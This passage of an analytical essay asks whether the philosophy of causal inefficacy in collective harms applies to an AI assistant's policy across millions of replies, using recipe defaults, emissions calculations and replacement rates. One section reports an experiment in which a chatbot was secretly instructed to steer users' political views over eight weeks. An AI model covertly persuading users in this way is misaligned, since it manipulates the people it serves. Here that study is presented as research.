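# Does causal inefficacy apply to an AI assistant's policy across millions of interactions?

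## What does it mean to say that one act makes no difference?

A collective harm is a harm that many acts produce together, although none of them seems to cause it alone. Climate change is the usual example, and the suffering of animals on factory farms is another. Anyone who contributes to such a harm can say that their own contribution changes nothing. This lack of effect, real or apparent, is called causal inefficacy. A diner who orders beef can claim it with some confidence, because it is hard to believe that any rancher would raise one fewer animal if the diner ordered pasta instead. When an AI assistant suggests a beef recipe for dinner, its suggestion has about as much effect within that conversation as the diner's order, but the same system makes the same kind of suggestion to millions of people. Whether the diner's excuse also works for the assistant depends on what "makes no difference"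 means, and people use the phrase for at least three different things.

### The inefficacy problem

The philosopher Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, gives the problem two parts. If enough people make a certain choice, they avoid or reduce serious harm; yet no single choice of that kind, on a given occasion, seems to make a difference. As an argument in the diner's defence, it runs like this:

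1. Together, acts of this kind do serious harm.
2. This act does not change that harm. Things go just as badly with it as without it.
3. An act that changes nothing about a harm is not wrong because of its effects on that harm.
4. So this act is not wrong because of its effects on that harm.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 makes it uncomfortable. A group can have a duty that its individual members don't have, so "each of us must stop" doesn't follow from "we must stop", though premise 1 makes that inference tempting. Budolfson's *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility* gives a counterexample. A crowd is stampeding and killing bystanders. Anyone who stops running alone will be trampled to death, but everyone has a button, and once more than half the crowd has pressed theirs, a device stops them all safely. The crowd as a whole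 ought to stop, but each person who has pressed the button may keep running.

The conclusion concerns only an act's effects, so it doesn't permit stealing something that another thief would have taken anyway. As Budolfson notes, the owner's rights still count against the theft. But the problem goes beyond whether an act is wrong. Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that if taking the car instead of the subway changes nothing, it is unclear that taking the subway has any climate-related point. The driver then has no climate-related duty to take the subway and seems to have no climate-related reason to do so either.

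### The Sunday drive

The standard case comes from *It's Not My Fault*, in which Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagined driving a fuel-hungry sport utility vehicle on a fine Sunday afternoon, purely for fun. He left out commuting and shopping because a driver who has to get to work has an excuse that would complicate the question. He then considered the moral principles that might condemn the drive and concluded that none of them shows that individuals have an obligation to cut their emissions.

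Part of Sinnott-Armstrong's case is that global warming will happen with or without the drive, and that the drive could not cause it alone. But an act can cause harm without being either necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose it takes three people to push an occupied car off a cliff and five are already pushing. A sixth who joins in still helps to cause the death. Sinnott-Armstrong explains this by saying that the sixth person, unlike the Sunday driver, means harm and is doing something unusual. The appeal to what is usual looks like the weak point, because owning slaves was once usual. He could answer, though, that a slaveholder's conduct is enough to do the harm by itself.

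Sinnott-Armstrong does think that people have a duty to get their governments to act on climate change. But Nefsky observes that the same challenge can arise there, because it is hard to believe that a government's decision depends on one more signature or protester. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) later defended driving a gas-guzzler for fun against the objections that it exemplifies a vice, contributes to harm, has negative expected value or exceeds the driver's fair share of emissions.

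Many readers cannot believe the result once they picture a whole life of such drives. Nefsky's character Ms. Lavish has an indoor pool and gas heaters on her roof deck, takes her SUV to a grocery store down the street, flies away for weekends and goes for the Sunday drive most weeks. Nefsky thinks the facts about climate change surely count against living like this, but that conviction does not show which premise is false.

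One response, the virtue answer, does not require rejecting premise 2. On this view, the drive may change nothing, but it is still bad when it shows selfishness or indifference in someone who knows what emissions do. *Climate Change and Virtue Ethics* (Galvagni 2023) surveys this response. Philosophers such as Dale Jamieson and Ronald Sandler turned to character partly because individual acts seemed to make no difference, so if an assistant's behaviour does have effects, there is less reason to turn to the virtue answer.

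### Three ways to make no difference

Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, rejects several mistaken reasons for thinking that an act makes no difference. One is "Climate change will happen whatever I do", but climate change can be more or less severe. Another is "My contribution is tiny next to the problem", but a small share of the solution can still be a large effect. For example, paying for one child's schooling leaves global poverty roughly unchanged but may transform the child's life. Three better reasons remain, and they are easy to confuse because all three can apply to a single purchase.

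An act's effect may be too small to matter. Nefsky uses Derek Parfit's example, Drops of Water. Ten thousand men lie in a desert in intense thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share its load equally among the men. If everyone pours, the men's suffering ends. But one pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which is too little to feel. Following Shelly Kagan, Nefsky separates the "underlying dimension", here the water in the cart, from the outcome that matters morally, here the thirst. The worry is that adding a pint to the cart doesn't reduce anyone's thirst at all.

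To answer that worry, one has to show that tiny changes in the underlying quantity affect the outcome. Some philosophers think they must, since otherwise ten thousand additions that each relieve nothing would together relieve a great deal. Nefsky identifies this reasoning as a form of the sorites, the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. She thinks an unsolved paradox should be confronted, not used as a proof. Venkatesh does not take a side, and for this report it is enough that the dispute is unresolved.

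An act may also be said to make no difference because it probably won't cross a threshold, a point at which one more act triggers a large change. Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, cites the meat company Tyson, which produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 fiscal year. Nobody there adjusts production over one unsold bird. But perhaps managers review sales monthly and cut production by 1,000 birds for every 1,000 they fail to sell. A shopper who skips the chicken would then have a one in 1,000 chance of sparing 1,000 birds, an average of one bird per chicken skipped. This is the core of the expected-effect reply. Its weak spot is the assumption that supply chains respond this predictably, since real ones may have buffers, slack that absorbs small changes.

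Here the possible effect is large but unlikely, whereas in the desert the effect is minute. A blog post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), quotes Nefsky distinguishing "an extremely small chance", as in voting, from a chance of making "only a very tiny difference". An argument about small chances does not apply to the pint of water if no one could ever feel a change, however many times the chance was taken.

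One act may also make no difference because someone else would do the same. Venkatesh takes an example from Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, can have a job researching chemical weapons, and he knows that if he declines it, another scientist will accept and do equivalent work. The job's effect is neither tiny nor improbable, yet George's refusal changes nothing because the research goes ahead either way. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption. This report uses "replacement" to mean the share of the harm avoided by one agent's restraint that happens anyway through someone else. In George's case the share is 100%. For most real purchases and emissions it is probably lower, in which case holding back does some good, but less than it appears to.

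If George's replacement is complete, the expected effect of his refusing is zero however high the stakes, so calculating expected effects more carefully can't show that his refusal makes a difference. Evidence about replacement also wouldn't help anyone decide whether a drop of water can matter to a thirsty man. Each claim needs its own answer, and premise 2 may still be true after one of them has been refuted.

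### Model, instance and response policy

Applying any of this to an AI assistant first requires saying what the act is and who performs it. An assistant such as Anthropic's Claude runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training, and they stay fixed until the developer updates them. Given some text, the model computes what could plausibly come next, one short piece at a time. The developer runs the same weights on many machines at once, and each separate use, such as a single conversation, is called an instance. An instance ordinarily cannot see the other conversations happening at the same time.

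People disagree about which of these is "the AI". *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, reports six candidate framings of an AI self, including the weights, the single instance, the collective of instances and the character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examines a view that character traits reside in the model and show up across its instances. The inefficacy problem requires us to distinguish one reply, which an instance produces, from the general tendency behind it, which belongs to the model. We don't have to settle where the mind is, or whether there is one.

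That tendency is the response policy, the model's general way of answering a type of request. Replies can differ even when the weights are the same, because users phrase things differently and the companies that build products on a model add their own instructions, which can widen or narrow its default behaviour. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains that current language models also rely on randomization, so even the same words can get different answers. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software draws one. The model then continues from the text that includes that draw, so one early difference can make two replies diverge.

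A model's policy can make the total number of replies of each kind predictable even when individual replies are not. In a hypothetical example, a model asked for a dinner idea suggests beef with probability 0.6, chicken with 0.3 and lentils with 0.1. Nobody can predict the next reply. Over a million such requests with independent draws, the expected number of beef suggestions is 600,000, and the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 490. The actual count will therefore fall within 1,000 of 600,000 about 95% of the time. If the developer retrains the model so that the probability of suggesting beef drops to 0.5, the expected number falls by 100,000, but nobody could identify a particular reply that changed.

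Developers work on policies of this kind deliberately. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, which it describes as a crucial part of training that directly shapes what the model does. The document includes an exercise in which Claude imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and looks for the best response to all of them. Anthropic writes that because so many people with different needs write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The exercise mainly concerns the mix of people behind a message, some curious and a few malicious. Anthropic also warns that a system talking with so many people at once could affect society far more than one person would by nudging them towards its views.

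For an assistant, restraint means withholding or changing help that would add slightly to a collective harm. It could refuse to give a beef recipe, add a caution about emissions, or put lentils first when the user has named no ingredient. These options differ considerably in how much they reduce the assistant's helpfulness. Anthropic counts refusals of reasonable requests, needless caveats and unrequested moralizing as failures, and it denies that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. It also holds behaviour that nobody requested to a higher standard than behaviour on instruction, so suggesting beef by default needs more justification than giving a recipe for a beef stew that the user asked for.

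### What repetition can and cannot change

Repeating an ineffective act does not by itself make it effective. Nefsky supposes that someone who would have bought four chickens a month gives them up for sixty years, which adds up to 2,880 chickens. If a producer reacts to every 1,000 chickens but looks at sales month by month, it sees a shortfall of only four each time, even though the total is well over 1,000.

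An assistant's repetitions occur close together in time. Suppose that a model handles a million dinner questions in a month and that changing its default leads one user in a hundred to buy one chicken fewer. The shortfall that month is 10,000 birds, ten times the imagined threshold. Even spread evenly over twenty producers, it comes to 500 each, which may or may not cross a threshold but is far more than four. Effects too small to matter individually can also add up to one that matters. In Parfit's desert, whoever controls 5,000 of the pints can give every man half a pint. So premise 2 may be false of a response policy even if it is true, or very nearly true, of each reply. This doesn't settle whether an instance answering one question has any influence over the policy.

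Large numbers do not solve the problem of replacement in the same way. If every user who gets a lentil recipe from one assistant finds a chicken recipe elsewhere and buys the chicken anyway, the assistant prevents no purchases, even over a million interactions. If nine in ten do so, a change of default that would otherwise prevent 10,000 purchases prevents 1,000.

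## Do an assistant's tiny effects add up to something that matters?

We can assume for now that every purchase an assistant prevents stays prevented, and that no rival assistant supplies the beef recipe instead. Anyone who objects to the beef suggestion because of its effects must still show that changing a dinner has consequences beyond the meal itself. The usual argument for this relies on probabilities. Critics have found cases where it fails for a single shopper, but in some of those cases it works for a response policy that influences thousands of shoppers at once.

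### The expected-effect argument

An act's expected effect is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. For the shopper with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sparing 1,000 chickens, that comes to one chicken. The chance is 1 in 1,000 because the shopper has no idea how close the supplier is to changing its order, so every position in the batch is equally likely to them. Batches of 50 or 50,000 give the same answer because the batch size cancels out.

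Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan each defended a version of this argument. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) quotes all three before criticizing them. Singer considered a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as good as the certainty of saving ten. Norcross imagined 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year, and an industry that responds only when 10,000 of them give up chicken. Each such group spares 250,000 birds a year, so a person with a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a group spares 25 on average, the number they would have eaten. Singer and Norcross both said their figures were guesses and that the exact numbers didn't matter. Kagan added a reason to expect the size of each order to match the number of purchases that triggers it. A butcher wants to avoid both shortages and rotting stock, so orders have to follow purchases.

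If they are right, the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all acts of its kind, so the diner's excuse fails even without considering AI.

### Buffers

Budolfson's counterexample is a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 every month anyway and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts. But one purchase would have an expected effect of one shirt only if the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt this month were 1 in 5,000. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, that chance is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of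 buying a shirt is about 0.00000006 of a shirt.

According to Budolfson, the mistake is to treat someone who doesn't know the exact count as if they knew nothing about it. People often know they are far from a threshold, and then 1/n is the wrong probability. Real supply chains have equivalents of Richard's stove, such as the out-of-date meat that goes to a dog food plant. Budolfson's account of American beef is especially relevant to a recipe assistant. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as their budget allows and accept whatever profit results, so a one-cent change in cattle prices barely affects herd size. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many as their permits allow.

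In reply, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, concede that the original argument was too quick. They rebuild it in two steps, beginning with large numbers. Using a published estimate of how the chicken market responds to demand, they calculate that a million extra purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, would lead farms to raise about 760,000 more chickens. (Higher prices put off some other buyers, which is why the figure is below a million.)

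Their other step is to infer the effect of one purchase from the effect of many. The effects of a million purchases sum to 760,000, so they average 0.76 each. If the next purchase had an expected effect near zero, some later purchase would need a much larger one, and it is hard to see why any would have it. A million scattered purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, while an average supermarket sells meat from more than a thousand chickens a week. Buying a few more chickens in Arizona should not greatly change the effect of buying one in New Jersey.

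Isaacs and colleagues also have an argument that works even if production moves in large, irregular jumps. Nobody knows the nation's yearly chicken consumption to the nearest million. Suppose someone's best guess is 9.6 billion, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The chance that the true figure falls in any particular range one million wide is then at most about 4%, so the person can't be confident of being far from a jump. On these numbers, they calculate that one purchase raises expected production by at least 0.68 of a chicken.

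Richard's customers escape this argument only because they know his sales so precisely. Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* makes a related point against Nefsky, who had relied on Budolfson's buffers in a survey of the problem. The buffers absorb a purchase only if demand is stable or predictable, and someone who is thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same.

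This seems a good reply for American chicken. It is less clear that it applies to beef, because the permits Budolfson describes could keep the number of cattle on public land steady even when demand changes quite a lot.

### What 50,000 purchases change

A response policy doesn't need much of this argument, because people dispute the step of inferring one purchase's effect from the effect of many. Budolfson doesn't deny that what everyone does together matters a great deal. If a change in a model's default recipe changes a million purchases a week, we can read its effect directly from the large-scale figure. If it changes 50,000, we still have to assume that 50,000 purchases have roughly a twentieth of the effect of a million, but that is far easier to believe than that one purchase has a millionth of it.

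In the simplest case, all 50,000 lost purchases fall on the supplier with batches of 1,000, which is then certain to drop 50 orders. If they instead fall evenly on 5,000 shops with batches of the same size, each shop loses ten sales and has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing a threshold, so the expected number of dropped orders is still 50. Each shopper is unlikely to affect an order, but the policy is almost certain to, because the chance that no shop crosses a threshold is 0.99 to the power of 5,000, which is less than one in a billion billion.

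A buffer also changes the expected effect per purchase. Isaacs and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Andrew Chignell, in which a restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month and makes about 20 sandwiches from each. The chain keeps that order as long as monthly demand is between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches. If demand falls below 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens, and it cuts the order by another 5,000 for each further drop of 100,000 sandwiches. Suppose demand is reliably close to 19.95 million. One customer who skips a sandwich then has almost no chance of changing the order. A policy that removes 50,000 sandwiches brings demand to the edge of the band and has about an even chance of triggering the cut. The expected reduction is 2,500 chickens, the number needed to make 50,000 sandwiches. Removing 100,000 sandwiches is certain to cut the order by 5,000.

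A policy's size helps, however, only where a buffer hides small changes more completely than large ones. Some buffers don't weaken the effect of even a single purchase. A shop that always orders a thousand more birds than it expects to sell still raises and lowers its order with its sales. Other supply chains lose information at random. Isaacs and colleagues imagine shops that send their orders by carrier pigeon, with one pigeon in ten arriving. This weakens the effect of 50,000 purchases by nine-tenths, the same proportion as for one purchase.

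The effect also depends on where the purchases fall. An assistant's users live all over the world, so a change in its default may lose each shop only a sale or two. If no shop were near the edge of its buffer, the buffers would absorb the whole loss, even though the same total would have exceeded a single chain's buffer. Isaacs and colleagues assume, without testing it, that production responds to slow, dispersed changes in demand as well as to sudden ones. That assumption matters more for an assistant's effect on farming than for the effect of boycotting one restaurant chain. Even a big shift might not reduce herds on leased public land until it made some of the permits not worth using.

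### Adding up the recipe suggestions

Suppose a developer changes a model to suggest lentils first when a user asks for a dinner idea without naming an ingredient. The daily emissions saving is n × p × h, where n is the number of such replies in a day, p is the probability that a reply changes what somebody eats, and h is the emissions saved by one changed meal.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of n. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University. *How2Everything* (2026), a paper about step-by-step instructions, reproduces a breakdown of ChatGPT use in which cooking and recipes account for 0.9%. Together these give about 22 million cooking messages a day. The total has probably grown since then. The UNU summary reports more than 700 million weekly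 users in mid-2025, and a BNN Bloomberg headline from the following summer reads *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). But in many cooking messages the user asks how long to boil an egg or how to make a dish they have already chosen, and a new default would not affect those. So 20 million a day is a generous round number for n.

Nobody seems to have measured p for dinner suggestions, and the remaining values below are also illustrative.

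| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| n, replies a day | 20 million | Rounded from the figures in UNU and *How2Everything* |
| p, chance that a reply changes the meal | 1% | Assumption |
| h, emissions saved per changed meal | 3 kg of CO2 equivalent | Assumption, for a beef dish replaced by a plant-based one |
| World emissions | 55 billion tonnes a year | Assumption |
| Emissions per extra death | 4,000 tonnes | Assumption |

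One reply saves 30 grams on average, since 1% of 3 kg is 30 g. Together, the replies save 600 tonnes a day, or 219,000 tonnes a year, which is about 0.0004% of world emissions. At one death per 4,000 tonnes, a year of the new default would prevent about 55 deaths, and a single reply would have roughly a 1 in 130 million chance of preventing one. Whether the policy looks pointless or important depends on whether its effect is given as 0.0004% of emissions or as 55 deaths, though both figures are for the same 219,000 tonnes.

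The calculation assumes that damage rises in step with emissions. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky presents Budolfson's argument against that assumption. Billions of other people are always emitting, so any dangerous threshold crossed because of one drive would have been crossed an instant later without it. The drive changes only the timing, and by too little for anyone to notice. Applied to the recipes, the argument implies that one reply delays a threshold by about 17 billionths of a second, and a whole year of the new default delays it by only about two minutes. If such tiny delays are worth nothing, the year's seven billion replies together achieve little.

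Nefsky considers the philosopher John Broome's reply that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny delay could change where a storm hits or how severe it is. She answers that such a change is as likely to make things better as worse, and that the two possibilities cancel out. She finds it a more promising reply that emissions may peak and then decline. If the peak falls exactly at a threshold, nobody else will cross it later, and each contribution will have made a real difference.

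Nefsky calls this coincidence highly unlikely, which is true for a single drive, but an unlikely effect can still have a substantial expected size. Suppose that dangerous thresholds lie a million tonnes apart and nobody knows where total emissions will stop. Thirty grams then has a 1 in 33 billion chance of determining whether the world crosses one more threshold, and 219,000 tonnes has a chance of about 22%. Each amount's expected effect is proportional to its size, as in the chicken case. This reasoning suits carbon dioxide, which accumulates, better than methane, which breaks down in the air within decades. Methane causes much of the warming from cattle, so the proportional estimate, though reasonable, is less secure for beef than for driving.

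### The users' costs add up too

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any victim to feel. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* reports that Nefsky adapted the case to have only one victim. Each torturer now adds about a fifth of a barely perceptible amount of pain and gets a nice back massage for taking part. The massage seems to outweigh the added pain, so the expected-effect argument apparently permits every torturer to press the button.

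Chappell answers that the verdict depends on details. Even a tiny increase in pain could be a serious harm if it lasted for decades, and a brief one may count for more when the victim is much worse off than the person who gains. If the thousand massages do more good in total than the victim's agony does harm, this raises the disturbing question of whether many small pleasures can ever justify one person's great suffering. That question would be just as hard if one torturer inflicted all the pain.

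An assistant's policy raises the same issue, because its benefits to users multiply along with its harms. Let b be the average loss to the user from restraint in one reply, such as a less tasty dinner, an extra sentence to read, or some irritation. If the emissions and this loss are measured in the same unit, the value of the policy over n replies is n × (p × h − b). Increasing n scales this value but doesn't change its sign, so restraint that isn't worthwhile in one average conversation isn't worthwhile across seven billion.

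If a tonne of emissions does $200 of harm, the 30 grams saved by an average reply are worth 0.6 cents. Over a year of 7.3 billion replies, the saving is worth about $44 million. If the new default costs users an average of one cent per reply, they lose $73 million and the policy does more harm than good. If it costs them a tenth of a cent, they lose about $7 million and the policy is clearly worthwhile. Comparing the saving and cost of a single reply gives the same result in both cases, since 0.6 cents is less than one cent but more than a tenth of a cent.

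The form of the restraint therefore matters more than the size of the audience. Suppose the assistant adds a caution about beef that takes five seconds to read. Everyone spends those five seconds, including the 99% who go on to cook what they would have cooked anyway. If people's time is worth $20 an hour, five seconds are worth 2.8 cents, over four times what the reply saves. Putting lentils first takes no extra reading, and only those who change their meal can lose by it. For them, 60 cents' worth of emissions must be weighed against how much they would have preferred the beef. If each of the assumed deaths were valued at $4 million, the harm would be $1,000 per tonne, and the five-second caution would roughly break even. The result therefore depends heavily on p and on the price of carbon, both of which are uncertain.

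The users' loss is not fixed either. *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods* (2026) treats plant-based foods as a practical substitute for beef but notes that people consistently rank flavour and texture among the strongest influences on what they eat. The researchers extended a generative AI framework with 469 plant-based burger recipes and used it to create six new ones, based on ingredients such as lentils, mushrooms and oats. An assistant that suggests a better lentil dish lowers b and probably raises p, since people are more likely to cook something that sounds good.

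Large numbers also multiply mistakes about what counts as an improvement. A default that replaces beef with chicken would probably reduce emissions, but more animals might suffer because the same amount of meat requires many more chickens than cattle. Chappell complains that people who argue against voting often confuse doubt about whether a vote has any influence with doubt about whether the voter knows which result is better. A developer who is wrong about chicken repeats the mistake in millions of kitchens, while a single diner who is wrong about it does little damage.

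Nefsky raises a further problem for such calculations. Ms. Lavish has an indoor pool and goes for Sunday drives, both of which seem indefensible. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and very occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips could produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure as one of Lavish's Sunday drives. Anyone who judges the drives by their expected effects must then permit both or condemn both, and neither verdict seems right. Similarly, if 30 grams a reply is enough to condemn an assistant's beef default, it is also enough to condemn many suggestions that nobody would object to, such as a slow-roasted dish instead of a salad. Multiplying by n doesn't separate these cases, because it increases the total for the roast as well.

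### When the number of replies changes the verdict

The formula n × (p × h − b) assumes that each additional reply has the same expected effect. If this is false, a policy can be wrong even if each reply is fine when judged alone.

Buffers are one such case. For a single customer of Chignell's restaurant chain, p × h is almost zero, so even a slight loss of pleasure outweighs it. For a policy that removes 100,000 sandwiches, the average effect per sandwich is a twentieth of a chicken. If sparing that much suffering is worth more than the lost pleasure, the policy passes the test even though one customer's restraint fails it. When thresholds have no buffers, acting at the scale of a policy leaves the expected effect per purchase unchanged and only makes the outcome more certain. That matters to people who think it reasonable to ignore very small probabilities. Isaacs and colleagues cite psychological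 research suggesting that people often round such probabilities down to zero without noticing. Someone who does this will see no reason to skip one chicken but should accept that a change of default affects the farms.

Harm may also grow faster than the number of acts that cause it. On a quiet hiking trail, for example, each visit might give the visitor one unit of enjoyment, while the total damage is the square of the number of visitors divided by 1,000. If an assistant sends 100 people there in a month, they gain 100 units and do 10 units of damage. If it makes the trail its standard suggestion and sends 2,000 people, they gain 2,000 units and do 4,000 units of damage, so the policy now does more harm than good even though each visitor behaves the same way. This can happen only if the assistant accounts for a noticeable share of the total, as it easily can for a trail, a small restaurant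 or a side street that drivers use to avoid traffic. A 0.0004% share of world emissions is too small, because even a steeply rising damage curve is practically a straight line over that range.

Deliberation also has a cost, but a developer setting a policy pays it only once. A person who stops for a minute before each dinner to think about emissions gives up about 33 cents of time at $20 an hour. That could easily exceed the expected benefit, so following a habit would be sensible. A developer that spent $500,000 studying its recipe defaults would pay less than a hundredth of a cent per reply over a year, so it may have less excuse than the diner for deciding that the question isn't worth thinking about. A developer with limited time can start with the defaults where n × (p × h − b) is largest and leave slow-roasted dinners alone, which partly answers the worry about them. This argument concerns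 what a developer should do when it sets a policy, not whether one reply can choose the policy.

### Do small influences add up?

So far we have assumed that p is 1%, and that it is the same for the first lentil suggestion a person gets and the fiftieth. The closest thing to a test of this is research on political persuasion, which has found both very large and very small effects, depending on how the assistant tries to influence people.

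Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found in experiments with 6,923 people that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. But the researchers had assigned the AI a particular question in these conversations. In the essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that nothing comparable has shown up outside such studies.

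Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the two situations directly. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

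The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved it by about 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for stealth persuasion, which was just large enough to pass the researchers' one-sided test.

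Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more opportunities. Lack of exposure doesn't explain everything, because Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received at least one of the intended arguments. When the chatbot did raise the subject, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

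For an assistant with a huge audience, it matters whether such effects add across people or within one person. Adding them across people is mostly a matter of counting. If the 1-point shift is real and applies to 100 million users, a million of them change sides, even if none of them notices any influence. But a shift that small is hard to confirm. By a standard power calculation, an experiment like this one would need about 37,000 participants to detect it reliably, over fourteen times the 2,566 who completed the final survey. A recipe default with a p of 1% could have the effects calculated above and still go undetected in a study of ordinary size. Because such small effects are hard to detect, we also can't simply assume that p is 1%.

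The experiment gives some reason to doubt that effects add up within one person. The researchers estimated in advance which participants' conversations would offer the most openings for persuasion. The top third went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect, and there are hints that it faded. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chats had offered an opening in the final day before the survey and 0.059 among those with one in the final week, although these groups were not randomly assigned. Still, the experiment could have missed a cumulative effect, because even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations and the confidence interval for the influence of extra exposure is wide enough to include a doubling of the small overall effect.

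The effects of dinner suggestions are easier to add up than those of political arguments. The user has already asked for an idea, and the assistant only has to change one evening's meal, not anyone's opinion. Savings from different households sum, as do savings from different evenings in the same household, unless one meal affects another. A family that eats lentils on Monday may feel entitled to steak on Tuesday, or may learn to skip the first suggestion, in which case p falls with each repetition. It may also find a dish it likes and cook it every week without being prompted, so that one reply saves far more than 3 kg.

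Users may also react to the policy itself. Although the stealth instructions were mild, people in that group were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send detectably fewer messages during the eight weeks. If a recipe default had a similar effect, it would raise b in the formula and eventually lower n.

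A developer is much better placed than outside researchers to find out. It could give the new default to a random half of its users and compare millions of conversations. That would be enough to detect a difference well below one percentage point in the share of users who ask for the full lentil recipe, though the developer would not see what they then cooked.

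## Would the harm happen anyway if the assistant held back?

Even if a developer knew exactly how many users had accepted the lentil recipe, it wouldn't know how much less beef people ate. Some users might look up a steak recipe afterwards, and the beef that others didn't buy might get cheaper, so someone else might buy it. To allow for this, we can multiply the gross effect of restraint by 1 − r, where r is the replacement rate, the share of the saving lost in these ways.

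The lentil default's gross saving was 219,000 tonnes a year. The table shows the results for three values of r, under the same assumptions of one death per 4,000 tonnes and $200 of harm per tonne.

| r | Net saving per year | Deaths prevented per year | Value per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 219,000 tonnes | 55 | 0.6 cents |
| 0.5 | 109,500 tonnes | 27 | 0.3 cents |
| 0.95 | 10,950 tonnes | 3 | 0.03 cents |

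If the default costs users a tenth of a cent per reply, it is worthwhile in the top two rows and does more harm than good in the bottom one. The break-even value of r is about 0.83 for any audience size.

The rate exceeds 1 if the replacement is worse than what it replaces, and it is negative if others follow the assistant's example.

### Users who go elsewhere

A user who is refused a beef stew recipe already knows what they want. They can search the web, ask a rival assistant or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, so r is probably close to 1 for a recipe. A user who asks for any dinner idea and is offered lentils has less reason to look further. Changing the default suggestion may well prevent more emissions than refusing recipes, even though refusing seems stricter.

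No published study seems to have measured how often users go elsewhere after a refusal. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that researchers need much better evidence of what chatbot use replaces, for whom and to what extent. The existing evidence includes click data showing that people visit fewer source websites when an AI summary appears, and surveys asking whether people would take personal matters to an AI instead of someone they know. Click data miss what people do offline, and people can misreport their own behaviour. Neither shows what users do right after a refusal. A developer's logs would show that a refused user had left the conversation, but not where they went. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from social media research, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while.

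Any estimate also has to avoid subtracting the same loss twice. If a study measures what people actually cook, its value for p, the chance that a reply changes a meal, already excludes users who went back to beef. The estimate then needs to subtract only replacement through other people.

### Cheaper beef for everyone else

When many people give up beef, its price falls and other people buy more. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) shows that this offset matters even for a single shopper, whom economists usually treat as too small to affect prices. The paper models one consumer who cares about the harm, along with I other consumers and I suppliers, and lets I grow without limit. The consumer's effect on the price shrinks in proportion to 1/I, but the number of people responding to it grows in proportion to I, so their combined response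 does not shrink to zero.

Let S′ be the change in supply when the price rises by a dollar, and D′ the change in demand, which is negative. For each unit the consumer gives up, production falls by S′/(S′ − D′) and other buyers take the rest, so their share is r = −D′/(S′ − D′). Suppose a one-dollar fall in price makes farmers produce three tonnes less and buyers want one tonne more. If an assistant's users give up four tonnes, the price falls by a dollar, farmers cut production by three tonnes, and other people buy the remaining tonne, so r is 1/4.

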